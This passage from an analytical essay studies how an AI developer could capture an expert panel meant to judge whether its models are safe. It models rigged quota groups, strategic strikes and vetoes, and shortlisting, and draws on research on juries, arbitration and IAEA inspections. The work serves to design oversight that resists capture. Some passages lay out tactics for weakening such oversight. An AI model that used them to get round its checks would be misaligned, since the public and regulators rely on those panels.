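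Assembly organizers told Baharav and Flanigan that volunteers who lie tend to do so about traits that are hard to verify, usually by claiming to belong to a group that is short of volunteers. The organizers also thought that most liars act alone. This may not be true of AI experts, who often know one another and whose field includes wealthy companies with an interest in the result.

A quota for critics can make an allied majority more likely if allies pose as critics. Suppose the organiser reserves 3 of the 9 seats for known critics of the developer, and the pool of 60 contains only 6 critics, all impartial. The other 54 candidates, including the 15 allies, compete for the remaining 6 seats. The chance of an allied majority is then 0.5%, compared with 3.6% in a simple draw. But if 6 of the allies successfully pose as critics, the chance rises to 6%.

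An organiser could classify candidates from their published papers and interviews instead of asking them for their opinions. This would catch clumsy lies, but a candidate who expected such a quota could write a few critical articles in advance. Somebody would also have to decide whether a researcher who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but worth preventing counts as worried, and whoever makes such decisions has some power over the panel.

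Quotas based on employers and funding are probably safer than quotas based on opinions, even if opinions matter more, because records may expose a lie about employment or funding. An organiser could also reduce the incentive to lie by keeping each group's share of the seats close to its share of the pool, though this would rule out reserving extra seats for rare viewpoints.

### Who chooses the groups

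How much quotas protect a panel depends on which groups the allies are in. Suppose again that the pool has three groups of 20 with 3 seats each. If all 15 allies are in one group, such as people from industry, they can hold at most 3 of the 9 seats, so they cannot form a majority. Outsiders can rely on this if they know which group contains the allies, even if they don't know who the allies are. The protection lasts as long as the other members stay or the organiser replaces them with people from the same groups. If 4 of the other 6 members left and nobody replaced them, the 3 allies would outvote the remaining 2.

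If there are 5 allies in each group instead, the chance of an allied majority is 3.8%, slightly higher than the 3.6% in a simple draw. The chance rises because drawing an ally in one group doesn't reduce the number of allies available for the other groups' seats, as it would in a simple draw. Quotas on a trait unrelated to loyalty therefore give no protection against capture. A developer whose allies came from many countries could agree to quotas by nationality, which would make the panel look balanced without reducing the developer's chance of controlling it.

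An appointer can do much more harm by choosing the groups to favor the allies. Suppose it reserves 3 seats for specialists in biological weapons, 3 for specialists in cyberattacks and 3 for everyone else, which sound like sensible categories. If each specialism has only 8 candidates and 7 of them are allies, the allies have an 87% chance of a majority, even though the appointer has not changed the pool and the draw is fair.

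| Groups and seats | Chance of an allied majority | Chance that the panel passes an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| No groups (simple draw) | 3.6% | 26% |
| Three groups of 20 with 3 seats each, all 15 allies in one group | 0% | 21% |
| Three groups of 20 with 3 seats each, 5 allies in each group | 3.8% | 26% |
| 25 candidates with ties to AI companies (10 allies) get 3 seats; 35 without ties (5 allies) get 6 | 1.9% | 22% |
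| Two groups of 8 specialists (7 allies in each) and 44 others (1 ally), with 3 seats each | 87% | 96% |

The fourth row shows a milder alternative to the ban on ties to AI companies. Combined with a lottery, the ban cuts the chance of an allied majority to 0.04%, but it excludes 15 impartial candidates who have such ties. Allowing people with ties to hold at most 3 seats in total roughly halves the chance of an allied majority compared with a simple draw, and keeps some of their expertise on the panel. Whether that tradeoff is good depends on how much the panel needs people who have worked inside AI companies.

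Organisers of citizens' assemblies can defend their quotas with census data. If half the population is female, few people will object to a panel that is half female. No census shows what share of an AI panel should come from industry, or how many seats people who fear a catastrophe should have. If quotas were proportional to the pool of candidates, people would argue about who built the pool instead. Any allocation is therefore a political choice, and a developer, a campaigner and a foreign government would each make it differently.

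An appointer who has seen the candidates can also try many groupings and announce the one that favours its allies. Fixing the groups and their seats before applications open would make this harder, though an appointer who knows the field could still guess who will apply. It would help if someone other than the developer chose the groups and seats, or if the developer and its critics had to agree on them.

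A large gap between groups in their chances of a seat is a warning sign that outsiders can spot without knowing who the allies are. In the rigged example, each specialist has a 38% chance and everyone else has 7%. Such a gap does not prove bad faith, since the climate panel had an even larger one for a good reason. But an appointer with a good reason should be able to state it before anyone knows who is in the pool.

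## Questioning and striking candidates, as in jury selection

A fair lottery can still seat a candidate whom a few questions would have revealed to be loyal to the developer. American courts have the same problem because they draw potential jurors at random from the community. Before a trial, the judge or the lawyers question the people drawn (*voir dire*) and remove some of them. An AI panel could be chosen the same way, by drawing more candidates than there are seats and letting the developer and a representative of the outsiders question them.

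### From questions to strikes

Voir dire begins with questions about candidates' work, family and connections with the people in the case. The judge mostly determines how searching the questions are. Some judges ask all the questions themselves, while others let the lawyers ask most of them or send candidates a questionnaire.

A lawyer who hears a worrying answer can make a *challenge for cause*, which asks the judge to remove a candidate for a stated reason. Lawyers can make as many of these as they like. Many courts presume a conflict of interest if a candidate is related to a party or has money at stake in the result (Rose and Diamond, *Judging Bias*, 2008). More often the judge has to decide case by case, for example whether a man whose niece died in a drunk-driving crash can fairly judge somebody accused of drunk driving.

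Each side can then use a limited number of *strikes*, or peremptory challenges, to remove candidates without giving a reason. Each side gets 3 in a federal civil trial and 20 in a federal death-penalty case, according to *Ideological Imbalance and the Peremptory Challenge* (Revesz, 2016). Strikes let a party act on a suspicion that it cannot prove. If each side removes the people most favourable to its opponent, the jurors who remain should be fairly moderate. This is the usual defence of strikes, though Leshem (2019) argues that impartiality cannot fully justify them.

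On an AI panel, challenges for cause would remove candidates who own shares in the developer. Strikes would be more useful against a professor who has no financial ties to the developer but whose sympathies it knows from private conversation, but only if outsiders had some reason to suspect those sympathies.

### Seeing every candidate first, or one at a time

In a *struck* procedure, both sides question all the candidates before either side strikes anyone. In a *strike-and-replace* procedure, the sides see candidates one at a time or in small groups, and must decide whether to strike them without knowing who would come next.

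Moro and Van der Linden (2022), in *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation*, compared the two with a mathematical model in which both sides learn from questioning exactly how likely each candidate is to vote for conviction. Their simplest example has one seat to fill, and each side has one strike. One person in ten belongs to a minority group whose members each have a 0% to 50% chance of voting to convict, and everyone else has a 50% to 100% chance.

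Under the struck procedure, the two sides see three candidates. The prosecution strikes the one least likely to convict, the defence strikes the one most likely to, and the remaining candidate gets the seat. A minority candidate can therefore get the seat only if at least two of the three belong to the minority, which happens about 3% of the time. A simple draw would seat a minority candidate 10% of the time.

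Under strike and replace, the prosecution uses its only strike on the first candidate if that person's chance of convicting is below about 62%, which is true of some members of the majority. If it does and the second candidate comes from the minority, the prosecution can no longer strike, and the defence is glad to accept. Minority candidates get the seat 6.6% of the time.

For the same reason, strike and replace seats extreme candidates more often. Under the struck procedure, someone from the 5% of the population least likely to convict gets the seat only if at least two of the three candidates come from that group, which has a chance of about 0.7%. Under strike and replace, the chance that someone from that group gets the seat is 3.3%.

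The gap is larger for full juries. Moro and Van der Linden simulated juries of 12 with 6 strikes for each side, and counted how many included anyone from the tenth of the population least likely to convict. Fewer than 1% did under the struck procedure, compared with 27% to 29% under strike and replace and more than 70% in a random draw. When a minority of 10% held very different views from the majority, 2.3% of struck juries had a minority member, compared with 17.1% under strike and replace. The procedures seated similar numbers of minority members when the two groups' views mostly overlapped.

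If the main worry is that allies will get onto an AI panel, the struck procedure looks better, as long as outsiders can tell who the allies are. But the minority could also be the few experts who hold an unusual view, such as that the developer's whole approach to safety is mistaken. A developer that saw all the candidates before striking any could remove nearly all of those experts.

Strikes can also make a panel more one-sided. Flanagan (2015), in *Peremptory Challenges and Jury Selection*, proved that under the two most common American rules, strikes raise the chance that every juror comes from the same side of the opinion spectrum. No strike procedure reliably makes such juries less likely. (Flanagan is not the Flanigan who studies citizens' assemblies.)

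Strikes remove extremists, but they also remove the few dissenters from an already lopsided group. Suppose half of a very large pool leans towards trusting the developer and half towards doubting it. If the organiser draws 9 people at random, the chance that all of them lean the same way is 0.4%. If it draws 15 and each side strikes the 3 furthest from its own view, the chance that the remaining 9 all lean the same way is 3.5%. This is because whenever 12 or more of the 15 lean one way, the side they favour can strike everyone who leans the other way.

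### Whether questioning finds bias

Strikes and challenges for cause depend on accurate information about the candidates. In court, much of that information comes from asking candidates whether they can be fair. Their answers can be unreliable, because most people want to think they can be fair and find it awkward to tell a judge otherwise in front of strangers.

Rose and Diamond tested how much judges rely on such assurances. They sent 77 trial judges descriptions of six possible jurors, each with an obvious reason for bias. The juror ended with a firm promise, such as "Yes", in one version and a weaker one, such as "I would try", in the other. The judges predicted whether an average judge would remove the juror.

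Judges who read the weaker answers expected an average of 2.82 of the three jurors with some connection to the victims to be removed, compared with 2.47 for judges who read the firm answers. The difference was smaller, and could have been chance, for three jurors with a personal connection to the type of crime. The wording made no difference when 343 people waiting for jury service said what they thought the judge should do.

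The judges were reacting to hypothetical cases, and only 27% of those invited took part. But in an earlier study of 13 real trials, Rose found that judges never removed a prospective juror for cause if that person said they would be fair. One of those they didn't remove was a woman in a rape trial who had been raped as a child. Relying on a similar promise to choose an AI panel would exclude candidates who admit they might not be fair and keep allies who are sure they would be.

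*Batson Revisited* (Marder, 2012) reviews research suggesting that lawyers aren't much better at detecting bias. In one experiment, lawyers watched a recorded voir dire and predicted how mock jurors would vote. They expected to be right 71.9% of the time but were right 45.4% of the time. In another, lawyers and law students both made more wrong choices than right ones about whom to accept. A third study recreated the juries that 12 real trials would have had without strikes, and found that strikes had made little difference to seven of them. Lawyers rarely find out how the people they struck would have voted, so they can repeat the same mistakes for years.

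This evidence fits Marder's case for abolishing strikes. More recent evidence suggests that lawyers' suspicions do contain some information. *Down to the Last Strike* (Kostyshak and Sukhatme, 2025) uses trials in a large Florida county between 2015 and 2017 to compare defendants whose lawyers had used every available strike with those whose lawyers had stopped one short. A lawyer who runs out of strikes has probably drawn an unusually hostile group and may have had to accept jurors they wanted to remove.

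Defendants whose lawyers ran out of strikes were convicted more often, and for Black defendants the difference was about 19 percentage points. If the lawyers struck people for no good reason, running out should not have mattered. The comparison assumes the two sets of cases were otherwise alike. Kostyshak and Sukhatme checked this by accounting for the charges, the evidence and the lawyers' experience, and the result changed little. But they measured outcomes across many trials, so lawyers could still be wrong about a large share of the individuals they strike.

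AI experts' publications should make them easier to assess than jurors, though their private dealings with a developer are much harder to see.

### Discriminatory strikes and the case for abolition

When lawyers know little about candidates, they often rely on stereotypes. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not strike jurors because of their race, and it later extended the rule to strikes by other parties and strikes based on sex. To object under *Batson*, one side must first show grounds to suspect discrimination. The other side must then give a neutral reason for the strike, and the judge decides whether that reason is a pretext.

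Marder argues that the rule has largely failed because neutral reasons are easy to invent. Judges have accepted strikes because a juror stared, hesitated or lived in a certain neighbourhood. In 1995 the Supreme Court sided with a prosecutor who had struck two Black men and cited their hair and beards, ruling that a reason could be silly as long as it was neutral. Trial judges are reluctant to accuse a lawyer of lying, and appeal courts usually defer to trial judges. One federal appeals court upheld the trial judge in 34 of the 42 *Batson* disputes on which it published opinions between 1986 and 2005.

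The two sides' discriminatory strikes sometimes cancel out. *The Peremptory Challenge Accused of Race or Gender Discrimination* (Rose 1999) reports that each side's strikes in one county followed racial lines, but race had no overall effect on who served. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009) reports the same pattern in 277 civil trials. Even when the racial balance is preserved, though, strikes may affect verdicts unevenly. In North Carolina, prosecutors' strikes raised the conviction rate of Black men, according to *Race, Gender, and Juries* (Flanagan 2018).

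England abolished strikes under a law passed in 1988, and Arizona's supreme court ordered an end to them in August 2021. English judges and barristers told Marder that jurors put their biases aside. Marder thinks the oath, the judge's instructions and argument with a varied group of jurors help people overcome bias, and that strikes hinder this by making juries less varied. Marder would keep questioning and challenges for cause.

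This argument is weaker for an AI panel. A juror with a prejudice against bankers may well drop it after hearing the evidence, but a panel member who hopes for a job with the developer will still want it after deliberating.

Gabriel, a trial consultant, argues in *Understanding Bias* that judges mostly recognise only the bias jurors admit to, so abolishing strikes would leave parties with no protection against the rest. Gabriel blames discriminatory strikes on poor questioning, which leaves lawyers with little but stereotypes to go on. Trial consultants have a commercial interest in keeping strikes, but Gabriel's account fits the evidence that judges defer to what jurors say about themselves.

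The record of *Batson* also suggests that making a developer explain its strikes would achieve little. The developer could find a respectable objection to almost any AI expert in that person's publications, such as an outdated method or a careless sentence in an old paper.

### When one side knows more than the other

Suppose the organiser in the running example draws 15 of the 60 candidates by lot. Both sides see all 15, the developer strikes 3, and then the outsiders' representative strikes 3. The remaining 9 form the panel. The formula for a simple draw, with 15 places instead of 9, gives the chance of each possible number of allies among the 15.

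If both sides can recognise the developer's allies, the developer strikes 3 impartial candidates and the outsiders strike 3 allies. Allies then get at least 5 of the 9 seats only if at least 8 of the 15 candidates were allies, which has a probability of 0.6%. If neither side can recognise them, the strikes are effectively random, and the risk is 3.6%, the same as in a simple draw of 9.

If only the developer can recognise allies, it strikes 3 impartial candidates, and the outsiders then strike 3 of the remaining 12 blindly. If 5 of those 12 are allies, the allies get a majority only if the outsiders miss all of them. If 7 are allies, the outsiders prevent a majority only if all 3 of their strikes hit allies. The table combines these cases.

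| Allies among the 15 drawn | Chance of this draw | Chance of an allied majority if both sides recognise allies | Chance of an allied majority if only the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 18.0% | 0% | 16% |
| 6 | 8.3% | 0% | 50% |
| 7 | 2.6% | 0% | 84% |
| 8 or more | 0.6% | 100% | 100% |
| All draws | 100% | 0.6% | 9.9% |

Outsiders who can't recognise the developer's allies are therefore better off with a lottery than with giving both sides the same number of strikes. Equal strikes are fair only if the two sides have similar information. If the outsiders had to strike first, the risk would rise from 9.9% to 13%, because a blind strike is less likely to hit an ally before the developer has removed 3 impartial candidates.

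The chance of passing an unsafe system follows the same pattern, again assuming that impartial members are right 80% of the time.

| Who can recognise allies | Chance of an allied majority | Chance that the panel passes an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders only | 0.07% | 5% |
| Both sides | 0.6% | 10% |
| Neither side | 3.6% | 26% |
| Developer only | 9.9% | 37% |

Revesz describes a similar imbalance in American juries. Black and Hispanic Americans are much more likely to be Democrats than Republicans, while white Americans are split more evenly. A lawyer who knows only a candidate's race and sex can therefore target liberals more accurately than conservatives. Revesz estimates that strikes against liberals are about six times as effective as strikes against conservatives. In simulations with 20 strikes for each side, the average number of Democrats on a jury of 12 fell from 4.6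 to 3.4, while the number of Republicans rose from 3.2 to 4.1. Real lawyers usually know more than race and sex, so the true effect is probably smaller.

On an AI panel, the imbalance would probably favour the developer. The developer can easily find its critics, because they tend to publish their criticism. Its allies may have said nothing in public, and the developer may be the only party that knows who has asked it for a job.

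Unequal skill may have a similar effect to unequal information. In *Power to Bias*, Lehmann and Smith (2013) analysed 256 serious criminal trials in four American courts. After each trial, jurors rated on a seven-point scale which side they had favoured just before deliberations began. Lehmann and Smith compared trials in which lawyers took a large part in questioning prospective jurors, or used their own questionnaires, with trials in which lawyers did neither.

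When lawyers could question jurors more freely, jurors moved towards the defence by about half a point more if the defence lawyer was the more skilled than if the prosecutor was. A difference that large would arise by chance almost one time in ten. When Lehmann and Smith used only the judges' ratings of skill, they found that freer questioning had a clearer effect for skilled defence lawyers and no clear effect when the lawyers were equally skilled. Better lawyers may also have argued better during the trial, but that alone would not explain why their advantage grew with freer questioning.

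The racial make-up of the juries hardly changed. An observer who checked only whether the jury looked representative would have missed the tilt.

### Questions and records for an AI panel

Questioning can reduce the developer's advantage even if it exposes only some of the allies. If the outsiders identify one ally among the 15 and use their other 2 strikes blindly, the risk of an allied majority falls from 9.9% to 4.8%. If they identify two, it falls to 1.9%.

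Gabriel's advice for courts would suit an AI panel. The two sides should agree beforehand which issues might cause bias, then ask open questions about them and follow up on the answers. Asking jurors how they feel about law enforcement reveals more than asking them to promise to treat police officers like other witnesses. Questioners could ask candidates for an AI panel what evidence would convince them that a model was too dangerous to release, or when they last changed their mind about the developer. A candidate allied with one side could still rehearse good answers, so questioners should compare the answers with what the candidate has written.

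Marder adds that people may be more candid when judges question them individually and in private, and that a good questionnaire asks the same thing in several ways to catch inconsistent answers. In one study of 31 criminal trials, about half the possible jurors who had been victims of crime failed to mention it when they should have. Documents matter more than answers for facts like these. Candidates for an AI panel could be required to list their recent income, grants, shareholdings, job applications and close friends at AI companies, and any agreement limiting what they may say about a developer.

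The developer should also have to hand over its records of which candidates it has paid, interviewed for a job or invited to test an unreleased model, since a candidate might forget or conceal these things. The outsiders' representative should receive the records before anyone strikes a candidate, with enough time to check them. Candidates would lose some privacy, and a few good ones might refuse to take part.

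A neutral person, rather than the candidates, would also have to rule on challenges for cause. But even a neutral judge could skew the panel by treating published criticism as proof of bias and silence as proof of neutrality. For juries, Cole suggests that judges could give a side extra strikes if removals for cause have been uneven, and the same remedy might work for oversight panels.

### Who strikes for the outsiders

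A criminal defendant's lawyer can question and strike potential jurors, but outsiders who distrust an AI developer have no obvious representative to do this for them. A parliamentary committee could take the role, though foreign governments might not trust it. A campaign group might strike everyone who has worked in industry, including the people best able to find faults in a model. Three groups of outsiders could have one strike each, but then a rival company might remove someone the campaigners trusted.

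The outsiders' representative needs to be independent and to have enough money and technical help to match the developer's staff, given what Lehmann and Smith found about unequal lawyers. If the developer secretly controlled the representative, all 6 strikes would remove impartial candidates, and the chance of an allied majority would be 30%, about three times the risk with an honest representative who cannot recognise any allies.

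Giving strikes only to the outsiders would take away the developer's advantage. If the organiser drew 12 candidates and the outsiders removed 3 of the developer's allies, the risk would be 0.07%, compared with 3.6% if they struck blindly. *Asymmetry as Fairness* (Roberts, 2015) defends giving the prosecution and defence unequal numbers of strikes, partly because the arguments for abolishing strikes apply differently to the two sides. A developer could reasonably object that outsiders might use their strikes to pack the panel with its enemies, which the running example leaves out. It might accept the arrangement more readily if it could still challenge candidates for cause.

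### How strikes can remove every strong critic

Even with equal information, strikes can leave a panel without its most valuable dissenters. Suppose again that 6 of the 60 candidates are well-known critics of the developer, all of them impartial. A simple draw of 9 has a 64% chance of including at least one. If the organiser draws 15 and the developer can use 3 strikes on critics, the chance that one reaches the panel falls to 3%, because at least 4 of the 6 must be among the 15.

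In this example, the developer wants to strike 3 impartial candidates anyway, so it loses nothing by choosing critics. The outsiders cannot prevent this, however well they use their own strikes. The panel might still have an impartial majority, but it would probably lack the people most likely to notice a weakness that the developer hoped to hide.

Fewer strikes would do less damage. If the organiser drew 11 candidates and each side could strike one, the chance of keeping at least one critic would be 30%. The risk of an allied majority when only the developer recognises allies would fall from 9.9% to 5.7%. But when both sides recognise them, the risk would rise from 0.6% to 2.1%, because the outsiders could remove only one ally. An organiser who doubts that the outsiders can identify allies should therefore allow very few strikes, or none.

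Strikes also require more qualified people than the panel has seats. If only 12 experts can examine a system, a panel of 9 leaves 3 strikes for both sides to share, and if one expert declines to serve, only 2 remain. With so few candidates, the two sides might do better to rank them all, as parties sometimes do when they choose an arbitrator.

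## Letting opposing parties appoint or veto members

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute settle it privately instead of going to court, and agree to obey a ruling by people they helped to choose. Companies and governments that distrust each other use it routinely, so its methods might suit an AI panel that has to satisfy both a developer and its critics. Each side can appoint some of the members, or both can veto and rank names on a shared list. Nuclear inspection is another model, in which an international agency proposes inspectors and the inspected state accepts or refuses them.

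### Each side names some of the members

In a typical arbitration, each party appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third to chair the tribunal. *Selecting Party-Appointed Arbitrators Through a Screened Selection Process* (André and Rosenberg, 2015) describes a long dispute over this practice. In 2010 the arbitrator Jan Paulsson argued that a party's appointee may act as its advocate, and that the parties should choose every arbitrator jointly or leave the choice to a neutral body. A year later Albert Jan van den Berg examined 150 rulings on claims by foreign investors against governments. An arbitrator dissented in 34 of them, and the losing side had appointed the dissenter every time.

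Those dissents could have two causes. The parties may pick arbitrators who already agree with them, or arbitrators may start to favour whoever picked them. The two are hard to tell apart in records of past cases, so Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, ran an experiment with professional arbitrators. They described an invented case and asked how the parties should share the costs of the arbitration. They told some arbitrators, chosen at random, that one of the parties had appointed them, and did not tell the others who had appointed them.

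Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* reports that, among 266 participants, those who believed a party had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay. Because what each arbitrator was told about the appointment was random, the gap cannot come from parties choosing sympathetic people. The client was also imaginary, so participants could not gain a fee and future appointments from it, as a real member of an AI panel might.

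### Hiding who appointed whom

If arbitrators become biased when they know who appointed them, an obvious remedy is not to tell them. The dispute-resolution institute CPR offers this through a process called screened selection, which André and Rosenberg describe. CPR first asks the parties what kind of arbitrator they want, then sends them a list of candidates with their fees, availability and possible conflicts of interest. Within ten days, each party ranks its top three and may object to anyone it considers biased. CPR appoints two arbitrators from these rankings, and neither CPR nor the parties may tell the arbitrators which party chose them.

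Outsiders might trust a blind panel more than it deserves, although André (who worked for CPR) and Rosenberg see no obvious downside to blinding because, at worst, bias would stay the same. Blinding does not stop a party from choosing people who already agree with it. In the running example, a developer that knows its 15 allies can name them blind, and they will still vote for it. An arbitrator may also guess the appointer from each side's arguments, or a party may break the rule and tell its appointee. *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* (2016) calls the method promising but accepts that it has limits of this kind.

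Blinding would help most with honest experts who might come to favour whoever hired them. Sources disagree about whether parties want it. André and Rosenberg report that parties regularly agree to CPR's procedure, especially in financial disputes, but Rogers (2023) writes in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality* that parties generally avoid blind appointment.

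### Rogers's defence of party appointment

Rogers thinks that critics have overstated the evidence of bias. Van den Berg counted every separate opinion as a dissent, although some arbitrators write separately while agreeing with the result. And 78% of the rulings in that sample were unanimous, which would be unlikely if arbitrators always fought for their appointers. Rogers calls the experiment important but doubts that it predicts real behaviour. Answering a hypothetical question in a survey differs from spending two or three years on a case with two colleagues, and other biases, such as sympathy for the weaker party, may counteract any bias toward the appointer.

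These are good reasons not to apply the 20-point figure to real rulings, but weaker reasons to think the effect disappears in real cases, where arbitrators have more to gain from pleasing a party. In *Dissenting for career advancement*, Peinhardt and Miller (2026) followed 472 arbitrators in investment disputes up to 2022. First dissents favoured the appointing side in 70% of cases for investors' appointees and 76% for states' appointees, well below van den Berg's 100%. After a first dissent, an arbitrator's later jobs were 11 percentage points more likely to be appointments by an investor, 28 points more likely to be appointments by a state, and 17 points less likely to be as chair. Peinhardt and Miller warn that these are correlations, though they fit the idea that a dissent advertises loyalty to future clients.

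Rogers also argues that party appointees serve a purpose even if they lean towards one side. Three arbitrators who value good manners and consensus may overlook an obvious objection. A party's appointee can act as a devil's advocate, making sure the others confront that party's best arguments, and the other party's appointee provides a counterweight. If an appointee then agrees with a ruling against the party that appointed them, that party may find the ruling easier to accept.

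That last argument applies strongly to an AI panel. By Goldman's reasoning about agreement among experts, if a campaign group's appointee found a model safe, that would give other campaigners better evidence than the same finding from several of the developer's appointees. But outsiders get this benefit only if the appointee was willing to find the model safe.

### Why both sides name partisans

Suppose that in the running example the developer names 4 members, the outsiders name 4, and a neutral body adds an impartial chair. The chair, like every other impartial candidate, is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that the outsiders can find a new kind of candidate, opponents of the developer who would vote "unsafe" whatever the evidence showed.

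| Developer names | Outsiders name | Chance that the panel passes an unsafe system | Chance that it rejects a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 impartial members | 4 impartial members | 2% | 2% |
| 4 allies | 4 impartial members | 67% | 0.03% |
| 4 impartial members | 4 opponents | 0.03% | 67% |
| 4 allies | 4 opponents | 20% | 20% |

Both sides would be better off if both named impartial members. But naming partisans lets each side reduce the risk of the error it fears more, whatever the other side does. Rogers reports that the arbitrator Juan Fernández-Armesto has compared the choice of arbitrators to a prisoner's dilemma for this reason. If each side names four partisans to a panel of nine, their votes cancel out, and the panel is right only as often as its chair.

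Outsiders who cannot recognise the developer's allies may also appoint one by mistake. If the developer has taken 4 of its 15 allies and the outsiders choose 4 of the other 56 candidates at random, there is a 59% chance that they pick at least one ally and give the developer a majority. They could avoid this by naming 4 of the pool's 6 well-known critics, who are all impartial, but the developer would still gain a majority if the chair were an ally.

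Parties to arbitrations know how much the chair matters. The law firm White & Case advises clients to consider appointing an arbitrator the chair is likely to know, and notes that an inexperienced appointee may be less able to get the other side's arbitrator to agree on a suitable chair. A large AI company could afford this sort of advice more easily than a campaign group. Having a neutral body pick the chair would be safer than letting the appointees bargain over it.

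Appointees may also talk privately with the party that chose them. Rogers recounts an allegation that Slovenia's appointee in a border arbitration with Croatia told Slovenia's side about the tribunal's secret deliberations and discussed strategy with them. On an AI panel, a member appointed by a rival company could leak something more valuable, such as how the developer trains its models.

### Vetoing and ranking names on a list

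The two sides can also choose from a shared list instead of each naming its own members. *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, by de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, studies a common method called veto-rank. An agency sends both parties the same list, which has an odd number of names. With five names, each party secretly vetoes two and ranks the other three. The agency removes every name that either party vetoed and appoints the remaining candidate with the best combined ranking, settling ties by lot. At least one name always remains, because the parties have only four vetoes between them.

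If both sides are honest, the winner will be one of each side's top three choices, and no other candidate would suit both sides better. But a side may get a better result by being dishonest. Suppose the chair of an AI panel will be one of five experts, A to E. The developer prefers them in alphabetical order. The outsiders have the same preferences, except that they rank B ahead of A.

- If both sides are honest, they both veto D and E. A and B tie, and the agency tosses a coin.
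- If the developer vetoes B and E instead, while the outsiders stay honest, only A and C survive. A wins, so the developer gets its first choice for certain.
- If the outsiders have the same idea and veto A and E, only C and D survive. C wins, although both sides would have preferred either A or B.

De Clippel and colleagues proved that if both sides submit their choices at the same time and act strategically, no procedure can always guarantee the two properties that the result has under honest choices. Refining veto-rank therefore would not solve this problem.

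They propose an alternative called shortlisting, in which one side picks three of the five names and the other chooses the winner from them. If the developer goes first, its best move is to list A with the outsiders' two least favourite candidates, D and E. The outsiders then choose A. If the outsiders go first, they list B, D and E, and the developer chooses B. Tossing a coin to decide who goes first gives A and B an equal chance, as veto-rank would if both sides were honest, and avoids the risk of ending up with C.

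To compare the methods, de Clippel and colleagues recruited 158 students at New York University. Pairs of students chose among five options, each worth between nothing and $1 to each student, and both knew what every option was worth to the other. Each student used one of the two methods for 40 rounds, with four different sets of preferences. An outcome counted as bad if either student ranked it below their third choice, or if both would have preferred another option.

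| First player's order | Second player's order | Bad outcomes under veto-rank | Bad outcomes under shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | E D C B A | 27% | 18% |
| A B C D E | B A C D E | 9% | 3% |
| A B C D E | C B A D E | 12% | 11% |
| A B C D E | E C A B D | 21% | 10% |

Only 26% to 50% of the students using veto-rank answered honestly, depending on the preferences. Experience didn't solve the problem. Bad outcomes under veto-rank were slightly more common among students who met a given set of preferences later in the session, except when the players' preferences were completely opposed.

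Shortlisting did little better in the third row, where B was a natural compromise. Some students who went first left B out, offering only their own favourite and the two worst options. Nearly all the bad outcomes occurred when the second player responded by choosing one of the worst options, which left both players worse off. The 42% of first players who included B may have expected this. A developer that offered outsiders one acceptable name and two absurd ones might provoke a similar reaction.

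Real parties may also misreport their preferences. In records of labour disputes in New Jersey, de Clippel and colleagues found 249 instances in which an employer ranked the same two arbitrators twice, with neither selected in between. The employer reversed their order in about a third of these instances. The reversals suggest strategic ranking, though an employer might also have changed its mind or wanted different skills for a different dispute.

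### When the outsiders know less

The experiment assumes that each side knows what the other wants, which may be roughly true of a union and an employer who have bargained for years. But outsiders facing an AI developer may not even know which candidates they should avoid.

Suppose the developer has named 4 allies to the panel and the outsiders have named 4 impartial critics. An allied chair would then give the developer a majority. Of the 52 remaining candidates for chair, 11 are allies. The organiser can choose the chair by lot, or draw five names and let the two sides choose among them by shortlisting.

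| How the organiser fills the chair | Chance of an allied chair if both sides recognise allies | Chance if only the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 21% | 21% |
| Shortlisting, developer lists three names first | 6% | 35% |
| Shortlisting, outsiders list three names first | 6% | 52% |

When both sides can recognise the developer's allies, an ally can become chair only if at least three of the five names are allies. When only the developer can recognise them, it puts as many allies as it can on its shortlist, or picks an ally from the outsiders' list if there is one. Like strikes in jury selection, shortlisting therefore protects outsiders only when they are well informed. It harms those who can't recognise the allies, so they should ask for a lottery instead.

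### States that accept or refuse inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It employs the inspectors, but under its model agreement (reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists) it must obtain a state's consent to each inspector it proposes. If the state refuses, or withdraws its consent later, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the agency's head can refer the matter to its Board of Governors, a group of member states, "with a view to appropriate action". Early IAEA rules gave states 30 days to answer a proposal.

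A state can do serious damage within these rules, as Iran did in September 2023 when it withdrew its consent for several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, described them in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) as among the agency's most experienced, with unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. He said that Iran had removed about a third of the core group assigned to it, and conceded that the agreement formally permitted this. A diplomat quoted by Khaleej Times said that Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors, and that the team already had no American or British ones.

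According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*, the board took no action at its November meeting. A state that wants weaker inspections can thus remove the inspectors most likely to find something and still appear to cooperate, because others remain at work. It can also keep inspectors out of a site entirely, in which case no rule for choosing them can help. Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear* (2026) reports that Iran said in June 2026 it would not let inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed the year before.

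The running example shows why the number of refusals matters. Suppose the organiser puts the 60 candidates in random order and seats the first 9. The developer recognises its allies and may refuse anyone else. The next person on the list replaces each person refused.

| Refusals allowed | Chance of an allied majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 20 | 95% |
| No limit | 100% |

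A developer with unlimited refusals has as much control as if it had appointed the panel itself. But whoever receives the refusals can publish them, as Grossi did. Outsiders who learn that a developer refused 20 people have good reason to discount the panel's "safe" findings, even if each refusal came with a plausible excuse.

### UNSCOM and the fear of spies

States have an honest reason to want a veto because an inspector may be a spy. That fear proved justified with the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the UN Security Council created in 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had lost the war and had no right to choose which inspectors it would admit. UNSCOM borrowed many of its experts from governments, including the American government, and relied on those governments for intelligence.

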